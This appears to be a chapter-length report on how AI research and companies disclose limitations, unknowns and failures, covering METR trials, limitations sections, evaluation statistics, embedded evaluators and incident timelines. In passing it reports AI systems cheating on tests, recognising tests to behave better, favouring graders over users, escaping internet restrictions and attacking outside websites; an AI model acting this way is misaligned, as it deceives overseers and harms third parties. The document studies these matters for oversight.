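A clear result can also go out of date. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. This was statistically a positive finding, though it was bad news for AI tools. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that the programmers had believed AI was speeding them up.

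METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both are null results, and METR (2026) considers neither reliable.

By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

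Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes its benefit look smaller. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 70% on the other two. The average saving is 22%, but if the programmer withholds those two tasks, METR will measure 10%. Greater statistical power can't fix this, because more participants would narrow the interval around 10% without moving it closer to 22%.

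METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. It plans to try other designs, such as setting the tasks itself. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outsider's re-analysis, reaches a 20% speed-up by deliberately choosing values that favour AI, and cautions against treating this as a best guess.

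If METR had dropped the second trial without telling anyone, people would have kept quoting the 19% slowdown as if it were current. METR instead published the data with a warning, but Bowley reports that people soon cited the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure is based on ten programmers, and its confidence interval includes a slowdown.

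## How do papers and model reports say what is not known?

An admitted unknown, such as METR's warning about its productivity data, helps only if readers can tell from it how far to trust a result. Academic papers usually include such admissions in a "Limitations" section. Companies put them in system cards and announcements, and outside evaluators put them in their own reports.

### What authors admit when they have to

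Two leading conferences on language processing, EMNLP and ACL, have required a Limitations section in every accepted paper since 2022 and 2023 respectively. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) analysed 16,067 such sections from 2020 to 2025.

There were too many papers to read closely, so the researchers had one language model split each section into short passages and another label each passage with the kind of limitation it described. The second model could propose new labels, but the researchers decided which to accept, and the list grew from 18 labels to 40. They also labelled 150 papers by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the human labellers scored 0.644 among themselves and 0.647 when the model was included. The model therefore disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other, which is reassuring about the model.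 But scores this far below 1 also mean that the labels leave a lot to judgement, so small differences between the percentages below mean little.

The rule got authors to write a limitations section. Fewer than 10% of papers had one when it was optional, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. The researchers could find no discussion of limitations in 45 of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule.

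Authors now list more kinds of limitation in less space. The average limitations section in an EMNLP paper covered 1.9 kinds in 2020 and 3.0 in 2025, while the median length fell from about 153 words to 139. Each kind now gets roughly 46 words, down from 80. That is about two sentences, which is enough to name a problem but makes it hard to explain how much the problem matters.

Mentions of limited scope grew the most, from about 30% of limitations sections in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Within this group, the fastest-growing admission was that the experiments covered only models up to a certain size and that larger ones might behave differently. This is usually true and worth knowing, but an author risks little by admitting it, because most other authors could write the same sentence.

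Fewer authors admitted that their method had done badly at something. Thaeprasit and colleagues found such admissions in 7.5% of long papers at ACL between 2021 and 2025. The share was 12.2% in short papers, which more often present small experiments or negative results, but the difference could be due to chance.

The other 92.5% of long papers didn't necessarily hide a failure. Some had none to report, and others may have reported one in a part of the paper that this study didn't cover. McGreivy and Hakim could identify omissions in papers on fluid equations because they knew that each team had run the slower and faster methods side by side, but nobody has comparable knowledge of thousands of language papers.

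### Softened and standard admissions

Authors also tend to place positive statements around the limitations they admit. Thaeprasit and colleagues looked at the statements directly before and after each limitation, excluding other limitations. Future work made up 40.2% of the statements that came after, compared with 32.8% if the same statements were in random order. Claims of strong performance made up 17.5% of the statements that came before, compared with 11.8% in random order. That share rose to 23.3% when the limitation was poor performance.

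They call these patterns a "soft landing" and a "preemptive buffer", but caution that the order of statements doesn't reveal anyone's intentions. Both have innocent explanations. Future work is natural to discuss after a gap, and if a method wins on four benchmarks and loses on a fifth, an accurate description has to mention the wins. The softening becomes a problem when the limitation itself is left out. Ninety papers from 2025 never stated a limitation. Some said, for example, that extending the work to other cases was a topic for future research, and left readers to infer that those cases had not been tried.

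Limitations sections also differ less between research areas, such as translation and dialogue, than one might expect. Of the 1,160 possible pairings of a research area with a kind of limitation, only 32 were clearly more or less common than the average for the whole field would predict, though the test was strict and would have missed modest differences. *BAGELS* (2025), a project to extract and generate limitations automatically, cites earlier research finding that authors required to disclose limitations sometimes fall back on generic or irrelevant ones. It treats words such as "bias", "dataset" and "generalizability" as so standard in these sections that they should not affect the score of a generated one.

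### Why the study cannot show what the rule caused

Admissions about scope became the most common kind at EMNLP 2022, the first conference to apply the rule. The rule may explain this rise, but so may large language models, which researchers were adopting at around the same time. These models are expensive to run and come in many sizes, so authors would probably have had more untested cases to admit even without the rule. Thaeprasit and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

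The rule also changed who wrote Limitations sections. The fewer than 10% of authors who had written one before the rule were volunteers, who may have had more to say or cared more about saying it. Once every author had to write one, the average section could have become shorter and more standard even if no individual author had changed how they wrote. A comparison with similar conferences that introduced the rule later, or never did, would help to separate these effects.

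The study also covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether candid authors were more likely to be rejected, which many authors fear.

### Do reviewers punish honesty?

For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed or surveyed 30 researchers in and around machine learning about how they handle limitations. Over half said they feared that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One researcher said that listing too few or too many limitations was grounds for rejection, and described leaving out some known limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another included only three or four per paper, partly for the same reason. Two junior researchers recalled advisers telling them they had listed too many.

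The study did not check these beliefs about reviewers against their decisions. Many participants volunteered through social media and may have been more open about limitations than most of their colleagues. But beliefs can change what people write even if they are wrong, just as researchers who expected rejection left their null results in the TESS archive.

Conferences have tried to remove the fear that admitting limitations will count against a paper. When NeurIPS (2021) introduced its checklist, it said it would tell reviewers to reward rather than punish authors for being open about limitations. In the 2022 checklist, NeurIPS acknowledged the fear, promised to instruct reviewers "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations", and warned authors that it could be worse if reviewers found a limitation the paper didn't mention. NeurIPS still tells its reviewers much the same in 2026. ACL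 Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for ACL and EMNLP, makes the same promise in its checklist.

There is only limited, indirect evidence on whether reviewers keep this promise. ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines have an entry titled "Limitations != weaknesses", which tells reviewers not to simply copy an author's limitations into their reasons for rejection. The guidelines don't give figures for how often this happens. AI tools may make this copying more common, since *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that reviews written by language models overlapped with the authors' stated limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did.

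Even a fair reviewer may find it hard to keep the promise not to penalise honesty about limitations. The 2026 NeurIPS review form gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a borderline paper. If an author writes that she tested her method on only two models, a reviewer can reject the paper because two models are too few, without penalising her honesty. But she might have done better if she had kept quiet and the reviewer had not noticed. The promise protects only the admission, not the limitation, and this is probably necessary because some limitations are good reasons to reject a paper.

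The two-version test suggested earlier for records could also be used to check whether admitting a limitation lowers a paper's score. One version would point out the paper's main limitation and the other would not. If the version that did so scored lower, authors would be right to worry about being candid.

### Three wordings from model reports

Company staff who write about their own models don't face conference reviewers, but governments, customers and journalists may act on their wording. Three statements from 2026 show how much that wording can vary.

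In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. This statement alone commits OpenAI to very little, because it would be true whether the chance was 2% or 90%, and no later discovery could prove it false. OpenAI did commit itself by pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as critical.

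METR had a different problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The model cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, and METR (2026) published all three results.

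| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The test had few long tasks even before that, with only five of 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

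METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It could have published only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, but it also published the other figures, which showed that a scoring decision could change the result more than twentyfold. METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far above the best existing ones, a claim that later evidence could prove wrong. This conclusion is weaker because OpenAI supplied those other scores. Both eWeek and The Decoder reported the range as well as the lowest figure, so press coverage can preserve a warning when it is part of the result.

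The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was confident in a finding about cyber capability but declined to extend it to other capabilities. Academic papers make similar admissions about scope, but this one is more useful than most because many readers would otherwise have assumed that a model improving quickly at breaking into computers was improving as quickly at biology or persuasion. AISI made no claim about those other capabilities, so its finding isn't evidence that they are growing slowly either.

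### What a clean test result rules out

A company may also report that a model never failed in testing. We can use a simple calculation to work out how much this result leaves unknown, though people tend to read it as good news that leaves nothing unknown.

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests. If the requests are independent, the chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can then ask how large p could be before a clean result would become surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

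(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't show it. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million requests would take about three million tests without a failure.

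The calculation assumes that each test adds new information, but often it does not. If a company writes 50 questions and rewords each of them 20 times, it has 1,000 tests. But if the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the 1,000 tests give no more information than 50 would. Tests also add nothing if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better than usual, because they don't measure its ordinary behaviour. If q is the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use, and it never fails on the others, the limit becomes 3/(qn).

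| Result of 1,000 tests | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| No failures, all tests independent | 0.3% |
| One failure, all tests independent | 0.5% |
| No failures, but the model recognises 90% of the tests | 3% |
| No failures, but only 50 distinct questions | 6% |
| No failures, but the model recognises every test | 100% |

A company can count its distinct questions, but it usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognises, so it can't tell which row applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

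The 0.3% limit also doesn't hold against an attacker, because it applies to the average over requests like those in the test, and an attacker looks for the worst one. If a model fails only when a request contains a particular odd phrase, and that phrase appears in one ordinary request in a million, a thousand ordinary tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time and get a failure rate of 100%.

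Attackers who know nothing about the model's weaknesses can also benefit from repetition. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that seems negligible for one request may therefore offer almost no protection against someone who keeps trying.

### A template for a useful admission

In *REAL ML*, Smith and colleagues set out to help authors describe limitations better, starting from a four-step method for medical papers. Authors say where in the study the limitation arose, explain its possible effects, describe the alternatives and why they did not choose them, and report anything they did to reduce the problem. The researchers later put less weight on the last step so that authors who had done nothing about a problem would still report it.

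For an admitted unknown, it is more useful to finish with the test that would resolve it. The author then has four questions to answer: what the team did not test, why not, which conclusion could change, and what would settle the matter. The table applies them to three invented results:

- **Adversarial behaviour:** a filter blocked 98% of the harmful requests in a company's test.
- **Generalisation:** a network classified 94% of one hospital's X-rays correctly.
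- **Misuse:** novices planned a dangerous experiment no better with a model than with a web search.

| | Adversarial behaviour | Generalisation | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Attackers who reword a request after each refusal | X-rays from any other hospital | People with at least a year of laboratory training |
| Why not | The company used a fixed list so that it could compare models | No other hospital had agreed to share its images | Recruiting them would have delayed the release by two months |
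| What could change | The 98%, which might fall close to zero | Whether another hospital can rely on the network | The decision to release the model without extra safeguards |
| What would settle it | Forty hours of attempts by each of ten outside experts, with every success counted | The same network, unchanged, on 1,000 images from each of three other hospitals | The same trial with trained people, and enough of them to detect a doubling |

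Many authors would write only the first row, usually in a vaguer form such as "our results may not generalise". The reason in the second row affects how readers judge the gap. Readers can't blame a team for lacking data that hospitals refused to share, but they may question a company's choice to skip a test so that it could release a model two months earlier.

The third row is the hardest to write honestly, because the author has to name one of their own claims and say that it might be wrong. The fourth row needs details such as the number of experts or images, so that another team could run the tests and readers can check a year later whether the company did. "More research is needed" lacks such details and would fit any study. The trial of trained people must be large enough to detect a doubling, because a small one could easily repeat the problem that Hong and colleagues had with novices.

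This should fit in a paper, since each column of the table is only about 35 to 45 words long, roughly what an EMNLP author already writes about each kind of limitation. It takes more thought, so authors could reserve it for the one or two unknowns that might overturn their main claim and mention the rest briefly.

### Excuses and alarms

A more serious objection is that "we cannot rule it out" is too easy to exploit. If a model causes harm, the company that made it can say it warned everyone, even if it never looked into the danger. Other people can use the sentence to cause alarm, since it is true of almost any imaginable disaster. A company might even welcome some alarm, because a model that could be dangerous also sounds powerful.

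This criticism of the bare sentence is fair, and the template partly answers it. A company that has to say what would settle the question can't so easily use the unknown as an excuse if a week-long test would settle it. Alarming claims are also easier to judge if they state what the evidence rules out. Readers learn little from "We cannot rule out failures." If a report instead says "we can rule out a failure rate above 0.3% on ordinary requests, and we have not tested determined attackers," they may decide that 0.3% is acceptable for rude answers and far too high for instructions on making a virus.

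Readers learn nothing from "cannot rule out" if a company attaches it to every model it releases, so it also helps to check whether the same author ever rules anything out. METR's earlier report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gave a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR was evidently willing to reach a firm conclusion when it thought the data supported one, which makes its refusal to endorse a number for GPT-5.6 Sol more informative.

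The wording of an admitted unknown can't settle who should bear the risk while the question stays open. OpenAI responded to its doubt about Astra by restricting work on the model. Another company could word the same doubt identically and release its model anyway, on the grounds that nobody had shown it to be dangerous. Readers can therefore judge how seriously a company takes an unknown by what it does next.

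## What do AI companies hold back, and when is holding back justified?

University researchers can usually publish an AI model's failures without asking the company that sells it, but researchers inside the company need its permission. The company chooses what they study, owns the data they would need as evidence, and sells the product that a bad result might harm. It also sees how its models behave during training and internal use, often months before anyone outside can test them. If academics don't report a failure, another university can still run the experiment and find it, but there may be nobody else who can look for a failure that a company doesn't report.

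### Disputes over company research

In December 2020, Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, such as software that analyses faces or sorts people by race or gender. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting such work, and in at least three cases managers asked them not to portray Google's technology negatively. Earlier that month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on the ethics of AI, had left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to reduce them, and that Google was working to improve its review process. Gebru and her co-authors published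 the paper in 2021.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. They also said managers were reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look worse than rival ones. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. If the staff are right, the company held back successes because rivals could copy them, and failures, such as unfavourable comparisons, mostly because they would be embarrassing.

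OpenAI faced a similar complaint in December 2025, when Wired reported that it had become more guarded about research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team left in frustration, according to Landymore's summary of the Wired article, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was starting to act like the company's propaganda arm. Soon afterwards, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he was not against talking about hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world should also build solutions. That is a good reason to do more than publish, but it doesn't justify publishing less, because other people can't help solve a problem they haven't heard about.

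These accounts rely heavily on unnamed employees and internal messages, and none includes a count of the papers managers stopped. They are decent evidence that staff felt pressure, but weak evidence of how many findings the public missed.

Governments withhold results too. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI, invited about 40 researchers to spend two days looking for weaknesses in several AI systems. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, although a former NIST employee said releasing such studies was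 already very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

Officials could have cited security to defend keeping the 139 methods secret. But the researchers also found that some categories in NIST's own testing guidelines were too vague to be useful, and publishing that finding would have helped other testers without helping attackers.

The US government has also kept some of its rules private. In September 2026, a coalition of advocates asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell which failures a government review would look for.

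### What outside evaluators may publish

A company suspected of hiding failures can respond by letting outsiders look for them. An embedded evaluator belongs to another organisation but works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

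Anthropic and OpenAI have made generous promises to evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

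Researchers quickly set out what they thought such promises should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
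- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only through a process with a time limit.
- The company does not retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on funding even if they reach them.
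- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Reuters then reported that the companies were privately asking for much more control. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing having employees watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind already in use, which can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

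Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only the usual right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of the people familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

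The replies contradict the report less than they seem to. Anthropic did want approval in some cases, and a company that can remove any confidential passage has considerable control even if it never approves the rest. The extent of that control depends largely on how the company defines "confidential". A person with experience of past evaluations told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

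Relations worsened later that month, when OpenAI fired three safety employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which matters because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

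### The first results

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment ran for about 11 weeks. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

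In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that the assessment began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it does not directly test Amodei's promise.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. Apollo gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz gives them at greater length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

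| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and staff interviews | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
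| Further limits | Not part of the embedded programme | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether redactions took place and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

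The last row is the most encouraging, because if the evaluator can say that a company removed evidence, the gap becomes an admitted unknown. Otherwise, readers will assume they have all the evidence. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. The ban on results from internal models is more worrying, because outsiders cannot test those models themselves. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

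The access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluation team. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce confirms the approval requirement.

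### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Even an evaluator with full editorial control may soften a report. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, makes this argument in two posts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes overlapping staff, ties to the AI industry, and shared sources of charitable funding among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the forum's own standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to.

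The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides some evidence of this. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. The two groups told readers that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that OpenAI had redacted non-public information. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with the worry that it might deter other companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

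That concern is reasonable, and they were candid to admit it. But evaluators who censor themselves in advance, so that the company doesn't have to, resemble a researcher who never writes up a null result because she expects a rejection.

But Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling such evaluations clearly captured. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations rather than payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. METR also publicly contradicted Anthropic while the company was preparing for its IPO.

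### Two versions of a risk report

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, both of which METR read, contradict each other on how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped it up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the source of these details, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

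The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But it left out an admitted unknown, which was whether the company had crossed the line. Readers could not have known that Anthropic was even close, because "not yet by a factor of 2" would have been equally true of a factor of 1.2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall.

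This case is unusually informative because an outside organisation, METR, could compare what Anthropic knew with what it published. With most company reports, no outsider has seen the private version. Anthropic also deserves credit for giving METR both versions and allowing it to publish the disagreement.

### What the public learned about incidents

AI companies disclosed many things in 2026 that reflected badly on them. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic announced that its models had broken into other organisations. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research showed that as training went on, models could increasingly favour what their grader preferred over what users had asked for. These disclosures show that companies report some failures, but it is harder to tell how quickly they do so.

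The table gives the dates of some well-known incidents. Those for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The other OpenAI cases come from the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, and the Anthropic case from Anadolu Agency, all in 2026. Google described its own case in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024), and Reuters revealed Meta's in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025). In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date.

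| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; full reports on 26 August from OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| OpenAI: agents probed US government websites | Summer 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: an agent in training got around internet restrictions | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI |
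| Anthropic: models breached three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people | February 2024 | By 21 February | February 2024, from users |
| Meta: internal rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children | Until August 2025 | Already, since its staff had approved the rules | 14 August 2025, from Reuters |

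The Google and Meta cases are older and of a different kind, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies. But it does suggest that the timing of disclosure depends partly on who discovers the failure. Hugging Face reported the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Users could see Gemini's pictures, and Reuters had obtained Meta's document. In the other three cases, the public learned of the failure from the company, which therefore had more say over the timing.

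The third column, the date of discovery, would reveal a cover-up, but it is also the hardest to fill in. Anthropic kept quiet for about three months if it noticed the first breach in April, but reported it almost at once if it noticed only in late July. Publishing the date of discovery along with the date of the incident lets readers tell whether a company was slow to report a breach or slow to notice it.

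The table also has a file-drawer problem, because it can include only disclosed incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested this allegation. If it is even roughly right, most of OpenAI's incidents never became well known.

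### Reasons for silence

Companies' most serious argument for holding back is that publishing a failure can help attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this is true. It depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether enough people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

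Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can send every user a correction. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research. Many defences against the altered images described earlier failed, for instance, and a company can't correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If a flaw can't be corrected, a detailed report may help attackers for years.

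But this argument covers only a small share of negative results. Attackers can't use the finding that a new training method didn't beat the old one, that a benchmark has wrong answers, or that AI may reduce employment in some jobs. Even when a flaw is dangerous, customers deciding whether to trust the model mostly need to know how often it fails, not the method an attacker would need to exploit it.

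Trade secrets are harder to judge. McCandlish said Anthropic made the redactions because the information was commercially sensitive and because it could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risks that worried METR. The second reason is about public benefit and may well be sincere, but the same redactions protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter. The case for secrecy on safety grounds is strongest for the techniques behind the speed-up and weaker for its size, yet according to KSL the redactions also limited how detailed METR's estimates of the size could be.

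Legal risk gives companies a strong motive to withhold their failures, since an attorney general could quote a published list of them in court. But it is a poor justification, because silence here protects only the company, at the expense of the people it may have harmed. Still, if honest companies get sued and secretive ones don't, fewer companies will be honest. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

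Privacy is a good reason to withhold the details of a failure, but rarely the finding itself. Records of a failure may include users' conversations, but an evaluator can usually remove the names or publish only totals. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need some privacy too. If a company sees the questions in advance, it can train its model to answer them, which makes the test worthless. The paper argues that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets.

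None of these four reasons justifies withholding a finding because it is embarrassing, which seems to have been at least part of the motive in several of the disputes over company papers. A company has a much better case for withholding a finding if doing so protects someone other than the company, has an end date, and still lets readers know that something is missing.

### Telling some people, or telling them later

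Software researchers have long handled dangerous flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. OpenAI wants something similar for its assessors. The principles it published in September 2026 include time to fix the problems found before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

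A simple calculation shows why the delay needs a limit. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that attackers discover a flaw on their own. The chance that they have discovered it after m months is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

If attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering a flaw on their own, the chance that they have found it is 14% after three months and 71% after two years. A three-month delay therefore gives the company time to act while attackers probably still don't know about the flaw. After two years, attackers probably know, and those who don't are mainly customers and other researchers. The 5% is invented, and a flaw that is very hard to find would justify a longer wait. If the company can't correct the flaw at all, waiting only postpones the problem, and users may need a warning sooner.

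AI also lacks much of the infrastructure that software has for reporting flaws. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on a wide range of problems, and a shared system for passing a report to everyone it affects. The shared system is important because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. If a researcher tells only one company before publishing, its competitors get no time to prepare.

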